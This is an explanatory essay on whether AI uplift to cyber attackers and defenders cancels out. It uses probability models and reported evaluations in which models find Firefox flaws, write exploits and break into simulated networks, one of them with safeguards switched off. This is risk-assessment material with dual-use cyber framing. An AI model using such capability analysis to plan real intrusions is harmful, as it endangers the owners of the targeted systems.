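# Why equal AI uplift to attackers and defenders may not cancel out

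## What it means to give equal credit for attack and defense

An AI model that helps people break into computer systems will often help others protect those systems. Developers and governments that assess such models before release have to decide how to weigh the two effects against each other. Both are usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than without it. Offensive uplift goes to people trying to cause harm, and defensive uplift goes to people trying to prevent or limit it. Under symmetric crediting, an assessor lets each unit of measured defensive uplift cancel one unit of measured offensive uplift, so a model that helps both sides equally counts as adding no net risk. Most of the evidence on whether this is sound comes from cybersecurity.

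### One flaw, two possible finders

In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic used the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model to search the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser. After twenty minutes, the model reported a memory error that could let an attacker overwrite data with malicious content. The researchers confirmed the error and sent it to Mozilla with a proposed fix that the model had written. An attacker with the same model could have found the same error in the public code and would have kept it secret.

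Security engineers would call the error a vulnerability, a flaw that someone can use to break into a system. NIST, the US standards agency, also counts weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. An exploit is a working way of using the flaw, and a patch is a change that removes it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Usage varies, and Anthropic applies the word to any flaw unknown to the software's maintainers, whether or not an attacker has found it.

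Over two weeks, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had reported, as an attacker would. After several hundred runs and about $4,000 of computing, the model had produced working exploits in two cases. Those worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, the layer that contains the damage from a compromised page. Anthropic concluded that defenders had the advantage for now.

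It lasted only until April, when Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the exploit test with Anthropic's next model and got working exploits 181 times. The defensive count rose too. Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that the same model had helped find, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*.

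Flaws found rose from 22 to 271 and exploits from 2 to 181, but subtracting one increase from the other would mean very little because they count different things. The 271 are flaws in a browser on its way to users, while the 181 are successful runs against flaws that Mozilla had already patched. It is also unclear how much of the rise in flaws found is due to the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that spending on the search for flaws jumped at the same time, and that earlier models might have found many of them for the same money.

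Researchers who measure uplift are wary of the word. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show, and partly because different research communities use it for different questions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) narrows it to the change in a user's capacity to cause harm, and argues that only experiments with people can measure this. In biology, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that uplift is too poorly defined to measure easily; what counts as success depends on which attacker the experimenter has in mind. Giving attack and defense equal credit requires a unit of uplift that means the same thing for both, and no such unit exists.

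### The offense-defense balance

The idea that a technology can favor attack or defense comes from the study of war. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces it to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who proposed in 1978 that the relative ease of attacking and defending affects how likely states are to fight. When attack is easier, even a state that only wants to be safe has reason to strike first, and its neighbors have reason to fear it. A state can protect itself without threatening others when defense is easier.

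Jervis's idea of the offense-defense balance covered both how well spending on attack does against spending on defense and how much a side gains by moving first. Later writers mostly kept the comparison of spending. By the 1990s critics were complaining that the theory's central variable had no agreed definition and couldn't be measured. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a $1 million defense, the ratio is three to one, which favors the defender.

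Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, loosened this definition so that it would fit cyberattacks as well as invasions. They write the expected success of an attack as a function of what each side invests:

E[S] = F(A, D)

where A is the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and S any measure of how well the attack went. Two measures of the balance follow. One fixes a level of success and asks what the attacker must spend to reach it; the result is D divided by the smallest sufficient A, so a higher figure means an easier attack. The other fixes the ratio of spending and asks how much success it buys. Neither figure has to stay put when both budgets grow. In their models, equal growth helps attackers at first and defenders later. An article in War on the Rocks makes the same point about invasions: if both armies double in size, it is not safe to assume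 that the two increases cancel.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, since each one holds only for a given objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Lohn is more skeptical. He collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favors offense, nine that it favors defense, and 48 further propositions about its character, then considers how better AI would affect each. Some get stronger, some get weaker, and some do not change. He thinks it "probably not feasible or even desirable" to define a single balance for the whole domain, because people use the phrase to mean the stability of relations between states, expense, damage, coercive power and even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. The parties also differ, so a model that helps a ransomware gang attack a school may do nothing for an intelligence service attacking a defense contractor.

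Assessors of AI models mostly look at cost, success rate and damage, which don't always change together. Cost is the money and labor an attack or a defense takes. It is hard to estimate, and Lohn mentions estimates for offensive operations that differ by six orders of magnitude. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) measures the change in success rate as efficacy uplift, which is the expected probability that an attack succeeds with AI divided by the probability without it, so a rise from 10% to 15% is an uplift of 1.5. Damage is what the victims lose.

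Suppose a model halves the cost of an attack but doesn't change its chance of success. Efficacy uplift is then exactly 1, meaning no uplift. But if attackers spend the savings on twice as many attempts, total damage doubles. An assessor who measured only success rates would miss this effect. Nor could the assessor subtract a defensive measure such as hours saved per patch from those rates, because the two have different units.

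### From a test score to harm

A test score is also a long way from a victim. Between them lie six steps:

- Capability: what the model can do under test conditions.
- Access: who can get hold of the model.
- Adoption: who among them makes it part of their work.
- Use: what they point it at.
- Effect on a target: whether a system falls, or whether a fix reaches it.
- Damage: what people lose, or are spared.

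Some of the uplift is lost at each step. In the invented figures below, each side starts with 100 units of measured capability.

| Step | Attackers keep | Units left | Defenders keep | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 40% | 40 | 90% | 90 |
| Adoption | 80% | 32 | 50% | 45 |
| Use | 50% | 16 | 60% | 27 |
| Effect on a target | 50% | 8 | 20% | 5.4 |
| Damage caused or prevented | 50% | 4 | 50% | 2.7 |

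Equal scores have turned into a net gain for attackers, even though defenders were ahead in three of the five rows. If fixes reached 40% of their targets instead of 20%, defenders would finish with 5.4 units and have the net gain instead. Subtracting one test score from the other assumes that both sides lose the same share overall, which would happen only by luck unless their losses matched at every step. The arithmetic is crude in one respect, since it treats the two sides as separate when a patch that arrives in time stops the exploit from working.

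Existing tests make it hard to compare how much AI helps attackers and defenders. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that controlled tests give limited insight into real attacks. Most test isolated skills, and results from tests where the model can read the source code do not carry over reliably to targets whose code the attacker cannot see. Defense often has no score at all. Of the roughly fifteen cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI gathered, only one explicitly tests defense, by asking models to turn threat reports into rules for detecting intruders.

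Access depends largely on the developer. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, which kept most attackers away from it for a while. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download gives up that control. Adoption depends on the defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that predictions of a defensive advantage assume that companies invest in defense, and that an attacker who invests will have the advantage over a defender who does not.

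Defenders must also fix a flaw after finding it, which can be slow. Lohn notes that organizations have usually taken much longer to install patches than developers took to write them. When Carlini and colleagues published, about a month into their testing, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Attackers also lose a good deal between finding a flaw and exploiting it, as the sandbox in the Firefox test shows. A fix prevents damage only if someone would otherwise have exploited that flaw, which no test of the model can establish.

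### The case for equal credit

Symmetric crediting is still defensible, mainly because attack and defense draw on the same underlying skill. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. According to Carlini and colleagues, this ability came from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. Both sides need to find vulnerabilities, and defenders routinely break into their own systems to test them. A benchmark of vulnerability discovery therefore measures uplift to both sides, and an assessor would be wrong to count the whole score as risk.

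Leaving defense out also biases the assessment. Any model that gets better at reading code gets better at finding flaws in it. If the assessment counts only how this helps attackers, each new model looks more dangerous than the last regardless of its overall effect on security, and the assessment can only recommend restriction. But Bengio and colleagues caution that overly broad limits can slow the spread of defensive tools and weaken national security, because defenders build those tools with the same methods that attackers use.

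Earlier security tools give some grounds for optimism. When fuzzers, programs that feed software random inputs until it crashes, first came into wide use, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. Carlini and colleagues write that they did, but that fuzzing is now a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves. They expect language models to follow the same path eventually. Mozilla argues that when only expensive human experts could find certain bugs, an attacker could spend months on a single one while the defender had to worry about all of them, and that cheaper discovery reduces this advantage. Anthropic sells the model and Mozilla has an unusually strong security team, so neither is a typical source. They also argue that defenders will gain *more* than attackers in the long run, which supports giving defense some credit but doesn't justify equal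 credit.

One to one is a reasonable neutral default for an assessor who knows nothing about the later steps, but not once there is evidence about any of the steps. The skills of attackers and defenders also overlap only partly. Lohn lists work that only one side does, such as rewriting code in a safer language or setting up two-factor authentication for defenders, and weakening an encryption scheme or wiping a disk's boot record for attackers. Equal credit is most plausible for finding flaws, and there is little reason to give it for skills like these.

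### Nothing, less, or it depends

If net risk is offensive uplift minus *w* times defensive uplift, symmetric crediting sets *w* to 1. People who reject symmetric crediting may be making any of three claims, which need very different evidence.

Setting *w* to 0 gives defensive uplift no credit. Hardly anyone argues for this outright, but an analysis that holds defenses fixed has the same effect if readers treat its output as a forecast. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explicitly states that defenders should expect more successful attacks as AI improves, provided that attackers get access and defenses stay the same.

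Claiming that defense counts for less than attack means setting *w*, the weight on defense, between 0 and 1. This requires evidence that a defender's score generally translates less fully into outcomes than an attacker's does, across targets and over the years.

The remaining position is that *w* varies by domain and over time and can rise above 1. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the net advantage differs from tool to tool and that choices about research and deployment can change it. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could gain more in the short run if developers release models carelessly, and defenders in the long run. Slow patching in hospitals supports this position, because it lowers *w* for hospitals as they are now but is no reason to lower it for a browser whose maker ships fixes within weeks.

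Even for that browser, *w* can change over time. Suppose we measure uplift on both sides by flaws found. In March 2026, a Firefox flaw found with Opus 4.6 was more useful to Mozilla, which could fix it, than to an attacker, who would still have had to write the exploit largely by hand. A month later, Mythos Preview removed much of that difficulty. By June, Anthropic had found that the model could turn newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours, which had previously taken weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

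## Attackers need one success and defenders need coverage

According to an old maxim of computer security, an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. This seems to be a general reason to set *w*, the weight on defense, below 1. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, gives a strong version, in which attackers need a single weakness and defenders "must craft a perfectly secure system". Lohn more carefully writes that an attacker still has to get past every defense within a campaign, but can keep launching campaigns until one works, and that for many goals one success is enough.

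People usually argue that a tool equally good at attack and defense will help attackers more, because a system has many routes in, any one of them gives the attacker what he wants, and he loses little when an attempt fails. These three premises describe only how exposed a defender is today. The conclusion also depends on how that exposure changes when both sides improve, which can be worked out with simple probability.

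### The chance that at least one route works

Suppose a system has *n* independent routes in, such as a phishing email to a particular employee, an unpatched server or a stolen password, and each works with probability *p*. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of a breach is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attacker tries 1,000 independent routes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 63%. A defender who stops an average of 999 out of every 1,000 attempts is still breached more often than not, and to that extent the maxim that attackers need only one success is right.

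If AI makes attackers *k* times better on every route, *p* rises to *kp*. If it also makes defenders *k* times better on every route, *kp* falls back to *p*, and the chance of a breach is 63% again. This holds for any number of routes and any *k* that keeps *kp* at or below 1. The attacker's need for only one success makes the starting chance of a breach high, but equal uplift still leaves that chance unchanged, so the maxim alone is no objection to symmetric crediting.

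The symmetry breaks when defenders improve on only some of the routes. Call the share they improve on *c*, their coverage. On those routes the two gains cancel, while on the rest the attacker's chance rises to *kp*. The expected number of routes that work is then multiplied by

c + (1 − c)k

With 90% coverage and a tenfold gain on both sides, expected successes rise to 1.9. The chance of a breach rises less steeply, from 63% to about 85%, because a second way in adds nothing once the attacker has one. The table gives the chance of a breach for other values, starting from the same 1,000 routes.

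| Routes on which defenders improve | Both sides twice as good | Both sides ten times as good |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 63% |
| 99% | 64% | 66% |
| 90% | 67% | 85% |
| 50% | 78% | 99.6% |

A small gap in coverage hardly matters until AI gives both sides a large boost. Defenders can't always compensate for the gap by doing better on the routes they cover. Suppose attackers become ten times better everywhere and defenders close 900 of the 1,000 routes completely. The other 100 routes now work 1% of the time each, which gives one expected success, as many as before either side had AI. If attackers had become only five times better, defenders could have restored the original risk by becoming nine times better on the 900.

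The argument above assumes that AI helps attackers on every route, an assumption that favors them. If AI helped both sides on the same routes and nowhere else, the gains would cancel, however few those routes were. Whether it does depends partly on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Coverage can also grow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* accepts that a defender who invests enough could plausibly find every vulnerability in a system, which would bring *c* close to 1 for that kind of route.

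Coverage tends to fall short because companies add systems faster than they add security staff, which reduces the amount of defense per system, according to *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Companies sensibly respond by protecting their most valuable systems first, but a forgotten storage folder may hold the password to one of those systems, and the attacker decides where to look. A company that has protected nine tenths of its systems by value may therefore have covered much less than nine tenths of the routes to them.

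Defenders also have to know that a route exists before they can cover it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls than its earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models found routes to compromise it in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions might do worse. However, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in real cyberattacks.

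### An attack has several stages

The main reply to the one-success argument is that getting in is usually only the start. An intruder who wants to steal files may have to contact a machine without setting off the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and send the files out without triggering a system that looks for unusual traffic. Lohn points out that a mistake at any of these stages could end the attack. Professional investigators of intrusions can be impatient with the argument for this reason. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a blog post by a specialist in detecting attacks, complains that people who cite it often have no firsthand experience of investigating incidents.

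Along a single route, the attacker must get through every stage, while the defender has to stop the attack at only one. If an attack has five stages and the attacker gets through each half the time, it succeeds 3.1% of the time (0.5^5). Security engineers use the term "defense in depth" for layering defenses this way.

The attacker's improvements also compound across stages. If the success rate at each of five stages rises from 50% to 60%, the whole attack succeeds 7.8% of the time instead of 3.1%, or two and a half times as often. Defenders can respond by adding two more stages that the attacker also passes 60% of the time, which lowers the overall rate to 2.8%. Or they can strengthen one of the five stages until the attacker passes it only 24% of the time, which brings the rate back to 3.1%. One strong barrier can make up for several weak ones on the same route, so defenders do not need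 to cover every stage the way they need to cover every route.

Some attacks have very few stages. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other users' private information directly from web servers. The servers were meant to give users access to their own data, so there were few other defenses to get past.

A long sequence of steps offers little protection if the attacker is very reliable at each. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the model completed each one more than 98% of the time, and it would still succeed in about 36% of attempts if the number of steps doubled. However, the model started with access to the network, and the test had no defenders trying to catch it along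 the way, which the layered-defense reply depends on.

### Alternative routes, each a chain of stages

A realistic calculation needs both structures. If *q* is the chance of getting past stage *j* on route *i*, then

P = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − ∏ⱼ qᵢⱼ)

where ∏ means multiplying over all the stages of a route (the inner one) or over all the routes (the outer one). The Cloud Security Alliance calls this an "OR-of-ANDs": the attacker can use route 1 or route 2 or any other, but on the chosen route he must pass layer 1 and layer 2 and all the rest. In its example, each route has three layers that an attacker gets past 10% of the time, so a given route works one time in a thousand. With 100 such routes the chance of a breach is 9.5%. The association presents the model as conceptual, since nobody can measure most of these quantities, and its numbers are illustrations.

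Suppose AI makes attackers twice as likely to get past each layer. Any one route is then eight times as likely to work, and the chance of a breach rises from 9.5% to 55%. If defenders restore the 10% pass rate at every layer, but on only 90 of the 100 routes, the chance falls to 16%. If they instead add one layer to all 100 routes, and attackers get past it 20% of the time, the chance falls to 15%.

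For routes with *s* stages, the multiplier for expected successes becomes c + (1 − c)k^s, where *k* is now the improvement at each stage. The attacker's gains compound at every stage of a neglected route. Extra stages therefore lower the risk at any given time, but they also make gaps in coverage more harmful as AI gets better at each stage.

Attackers also choose which route to try. The Cloud Security Alliance compares two ways of stealing a company's data from the cloud. A direct attack on the database has to beat three strong defenses and works one time in a billion. The other way is to send a developer a phishing email, take over the developer's personal computer and use the passwords saved in its browser, which works about once in 2,200 attempts. Nearly all the risk comes from the second route, so making the first a thousand times harder would reduce the total risk by almost nothing.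 An assessor who averaged that improvement over both routes would greatly overstate the company's gain in security.

There is some evidence that AI systems take easy routes too. According to Martin, in the summer of 2026, models from four large developers got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. A defensive tool that finds subtle memory errors does not protect against an exposed password. Defensive uplift can cancel offensive uplift only if it covers the routes attackers would use.

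### When routes and stages are not independent

So far the calculations have assumed that each route works or fails independently, but real routes share parts. Many programs rely on the same software libraries, and a flaw in one library, such as the Log4j vulnerability that Lohn mentions, can expose thousands of systems at once. In the extreme case, all 1,000 routes into a company depend on one component, so either all of them work or none do. The expected number of working routes is still one, but the chance of a breach is 0.1% instead of 63%.

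For a single company, this kind of dependence lowers the chance of a breach. It also makes coverage easier, because fixing the shared component closes every route that runs through it. The Cloud Security Alliance lists multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and restrictions on outgoing traffic as defenses that protect against attacks by many routes. The dependence is less reassuring for a country, since the same flaw may expose hospitals, banks and power companies on the same day.

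Routes can also affect one another. Credentials stolen from one machine may give access to several more. The chance of a first breach stays the same, but the resulting losses may be much larger than if the routes were independent.

The stages of an attack are not independent either. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) linked publicly known vulnerabilities into 1,148 simulated networks, where an AI agent had to break into three machines in order, using each to reach the next. The best of the four models tested, Kimi K3, broke into the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. If the stages had been independent, each with a 73.8% success rate, it would have broken into all three in about 40% of runs. The weakest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, broke into the first machine in 44.3% of runs and all three in 23.5%, compared with about 9% by the same calculation.

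Runs that got past the first machine were therefore more likely to get past the next than runs overall were to get past the first. The later machines may have been easier, or some runs may have had no chance from the start, for instance because the model refused the task, which counted as a failure. Whatever the cause, multiplying the first-machine success rate by itself to estimate the chance of getting past several machines will underestimate attackers like these.

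The layered-defense reply still holds in a weaker form. Depending on the model, between a quarter and almost half of the runs that broke into the first machine failed to complete the attack. Jiang and colleagues also gave the agents considerable help by telling them which vulnerabilities the target machines had. When Kimi K3 received only an entry address and an objective, it completed 15.4% of the attacks. Increasing the number of visible machines from about 7 to about 50 cut Kimi K3's success rate by only eleven percentage points, but it raised the number of actions in a typical run by 70%. On a monitored network, each extra action gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

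A benchmark that reports one attempt per target doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by trying again. If a model succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts on one network, three independent attempts on that network would succeed at least once about 94% of the time. But a 60% success rate across many different networks might mean that the model always breaches 60% of them and never breaches the rest, in which case trying again would gain the attacker nothing. The difference matters greatly for an attacker who can make a thousand attempts.

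### What a failed attempt costs

The one-success argument holds only if failure has few consequences for the attacker. Lohn thinks this is usually the case, but notes that a failed attack can reveal the attacker's intentions, techniques and infrastructure. Defenders can use what they learn to block the next attempt or trace the attack to its source, so an attacker who tries more often also risks discovery more often.

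To see how much this matters, suppose each attempt can end in one of three ways. It succeeds with probability *p*, it exposes the attacker and ends the campaign with probability *d*, or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is

p / (p + d)

If *d* is zero, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually, and the maxim is literally true. But if each attempt carries a 10% chance of exposure, the earlier five-stage attack, which works on 3.1% of attempts, eventually succeeds only 24% of the time. Improving the attack so that it works on 7.8% of attempts raises this to 44%. If defenders improve by the same factor, raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 25%, it falls back to 24%. Equal improvements cancel here because only the ratio of *p* to *d* matters, even though the attacker still needs just one success.

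Recent models seem to have improved *p* more than they have improved the attacker's ability to keep *d* low. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion, or avoiding detection. Irregular also found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's result on Zero Energy shows that "hardened" can describe very different levels of protection, and that a network with stronger controls than usual may still be breached every time.

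A defender with good monitoring benefits from this imbalance, but if a defender has no monitoring, an attacker can fail any number of times unnoticed. Having an active opponent may matter a great deal. In live contests between AI attackers and defenders, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found near-parity when defenders had to keep their services running.

A deadline also limits how many attempts an attacker can make, as when they must disable a power grid before an invasion or alter a document before its owner publishes it. Lohn notes that in such cases a few defensive successes may be enough, if they delay the attacker past the deadline. AI that speeds up attacks weakens this protection because attackers can make more attempts in the same period.

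### Attackers who have to keep succeeding

A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has to avoid detection the whole time. The security practitioner Richard Bejtlich called this the intruder's dilemma in TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009). The defender needs to notice only one sign of the intruder to start responding, and the more systems the intruder spreads to, the more likely someone is to notice.

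The arithmetic is the same as for the 1,000 routes, with the roles exchanged. If the chance of detection is 1% a day, an intruder has a 2.6% chance of lasting a year. At 0.1% a day, the chance is 69%. The intruder also needs coverage, because any kind of trace can lead to detection. If AI makes defenders ten times better at spotting every kind of trace, and makes the intruder ten times better at hiding nine tenths of them, the expected number of detections rises by a factor of 1.9, the same factor that favored attackers in the earlier example.

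AI might be especially useful for catching patient intruders. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (Li and Zhu, 2025) describes a defensive agent with a long memory, which could connect a password reused today with suspicious probing of the network weeks or months earlier. A system that considers only recent activity might treat each event as harmless. The paper explains how such an agent should work but does not establish how often one would catch a real spy. Li and Zhu also reject perfect prevention as a goal and argue that defenders should design systems that keep working during an attack and recover afterward, so that a single intrusion does not amount to defeat.

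Detection doesn't undo everything. An expelled intruder can try to return, and he keeps whatever he has already copied. He can also plan for a short visit. TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) concedes that intruders are harder to detect when they stay for less time and take less data, but counts both as good for the defense because they limit what the intruder gets. That was reasonable when a person needed weeks to search a large network for valuable files. An AI agent that could find and copy the same files in an hour would give defenders far less time to notice it, and would not need to come back.

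## Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws

An intruder who gets in through a zero-day loses that way in once the defender finds the same flaw and fixes it. Fixing a flaw everywhere takes time, but suppose for now that defenders immediately fix whatever they find. Coverage of zero-days is then the share of the flaws found by the attacker that the defender has also found. Equal uplift roughly cancels if AI leads both sides to the same flaws, but if it leads them to different ones, attackers can end up with many more zero-days even while defenders fix many more flaws.

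### A model of the search for flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe work this out for a simple case. A piece of software contains *N* flaws. The attacker puts effort *A* into looking for them and the defender puts in *D*, measured so that one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. They make three assumptions:

- Discoveries are uncorrelated, so the defender is no more likely to find a flaw that the attacker has found than any other.
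- No new flaws appear during the search.
- Each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until it has found everything.

The attacker finds *A* flaws, or all *N* if *A* is larger than *N*. The usual notation for this is min(N, A). In the same way, the defender finds min(N, D) and misses a share (N − min(N, D))/N of the total. Because discoveries are uncorrelated, the defender also misses that share of the flaws the attacker found. Multiplying the two gives the number of zero-days the attacker can expect:

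E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table shows the result for software with 100 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 30 | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better search tool as equivalent to more effort. A tool that makes both sides three times as productive therefore raises the number of zero-days from 9 to 21 if each side starts at 10, and cuts it from 21 to 9 if each starts at 30. An assessor using symmetric crediting would record no change in either case. This pattern, in which equal growth first helps attackers and later helps defenders, is called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

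Where the turn comes depends on the size of the uplift. Suppose the defender starts by finding a share *d* of the flaws, and AI multiplies both sides' discoveries by *k*. As long as neither side has found everything, the number of zero-days stays the same only if

d = 1 / (k + 1)

Attackers gain if the defender starts below this share, and defenders gain if it starts above. The attacker's starting point does not affect which side gains. The dividing line is 25% for a threefold uplift and about 9% for a tenfold uplift. A large jump in capability can therefore help defenders who were finding few flaws, but if the same improvement arrives in small steps, attackers gain from the early ones.

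Having fewer zero-days may not stop an attacker who needs only one, and most of the protection against that attacker comes from finding the last few flaws. If a program has 100 flaws and searching all of it takes 100 units of effort, an attacker needs 1.1 units to expect to find one zero-day when the defender has found 10 of the flaws. The attacker still needs only 10 units when the defender has found 90, but needs all 100 when the defender has found 99.

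### Why the pattern occurs

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of invasions, where a defender with few troops leaves gaps along the border and one with many does not. They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce it, in any kind of conflict:

- Local defense superiority: an attack achieves almost nothing at a point that the defender has covered fully. In software, a flaw that both sides have found is no longer a zero-day.
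- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point. Here that means finding every flaw.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to find at least one point that the defender has neglected.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defense probably does not meet all four. Suppose an interceptor destroys its target 80% of the time and the defender fires one at each incoming missile. With 10 missiles and 10 interceptors, two missiles get through on average, and with 100 of each, 20 do. To reverse the trend, the defender would have to fill the sky around the target with interceptors, which would get in one another's way, so equal growth would help the attacker at every level.

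Software looks more favorable to defenders because a program has a finite number of flaws, and a defender could in principle find them all. But attackers can still exploit a known flaw wherever it hasn't been fixed, so local defense superiority holds only where patching is fast.

### New code brings new flaws

Developers also keep changing their software, which can introduce new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the long run clearly favors defenders only if they can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems and find them faster than new ones appear.

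Suppose each release of a program adds 20 flaws, and the defender then finds a fixed share of all the flaws present. If that share is 10%, the number left after each search eventually settles at 180. It settles at 20 if the share is 50%, and at about two if it is 90%. A thorough defender can therefore keep the number low, but must keep searching. Lohn warns that AI may also speed up software development and so give attackers more targets. If each release added 60 flaws instead of 20, the defender would have to find 75% of the flaws present, up from 50%, to keep the number left at 20.

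Defenders can look for flaws in new code before users install it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested how well AI does this. They collected 265 vulnerabilities from nine widely used programs, including Firefox, and traced nearly all of them to the code changes that introduced them. Eight AI models then reviewed the changes without hints about the flaws, and got credit for finding a flaw only if they correctly explained its cause. The best, Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the flaws, and the weakest, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%.

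At Grok's rate, about four of the 20 new flaws in each release would get past the review. The number would be higher if flaws already found and fixed are easier to spot than those still hidden. Every change in the test also contained a known flaw, so the results do not show how many false alarms the review would raise on ordinary changes. When a project develops its code in public, attackers can study each change at the same time as the developers.

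### Overlap decides who gains

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that discoveries are uncorrelated. Without that assumption, the attacker's number of zero-days is the number of flaws he has found multiplied by the share of them that the defender has missed. If AI triples the number of flaws he finds, that share must fall to a third, for example from 90% to 30%, to keep the number of zero-days level. The total number of flaws the defender finds affects the number of zero-days only by changing that share.

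In an extreme example from Lohn, a defensive AI finds and removes a million weaknesses, and an offensive AI finds only a thousand. The attacker succeeds if the defender missed even one of that thousand. If both draw at random from the same pool of two million weaknesses, the attacker can expect to find 500 that the defender missed. That number falls below one only if the defender's million make up more than 99.9% of the pool, so finding a thousand times as many weaknesses is not enough if the pool is large.

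Lohn contrasts this with nested discovery, where the stronger AI finds every flaw the weaker one finds and more. If the defender has the stronger AI, the attacker finds no flaws that the defender missed, however large the pool of flaws. To find any, the attacker would need an AI at least as capable as the defender's.

If discovery is nested and both sides are equally capable, attackers have no zero-days before or after an equal uplift, so symmetric crediting is correct, at least for this kind of route. But nested discovery makes any lead in capability more important. If an attacker finds 30 flaws and the defender finds 20 of the same 30, the attacker has 10 zero-days. If a new model doubles both sides' discoveries, to 60 and 40, the attacker has 20.

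Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that attackers and defenders might find more of the same flaws when they use automated tools than when people use their own methods. They calculated that more overlap would help defenders and could cancel the early advantage that scaling gives attackers. They had no data on how strongly the tools' discoveries were correlated.

### How often people found the same flaws

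Before AI tools, the evidence suggested that attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that when a defender discovers a flaw, an attacker is unlikely to have found it. If so, fixing the flaw takes little away from attackers, and more searching by both sides strongly favors them. His conclusion holds in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model when search effort is low. It fails once defenders find most of the flaws, because they must then also be finding most of the ones attackers find.

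Two studies in 2017 tried to measure rediscovery. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied a private stockpile of zero-days and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock*, looked at duplicate reports of flaws in widely used software, such as browsers, and put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe think Ablon and Bogart's study supports Rescorla, but not conclusively. Neither study could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet about it, so rediscovery was probably more common than either estimated.

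With these rates as the defender's starting share *d*, the earlier formula implies that defenders begin to gain at about a seventeenfold uplift if the rate is 5.7%, and at a four- to sixfold uplift if it is 15% to 20%. Smaller uplifts would have helped attackers. These figures are rough, because a yearly rediscovery rate is not quite the same as the share of all flaws that defenders know about, and the formula still assumes uncorrelated discovery.

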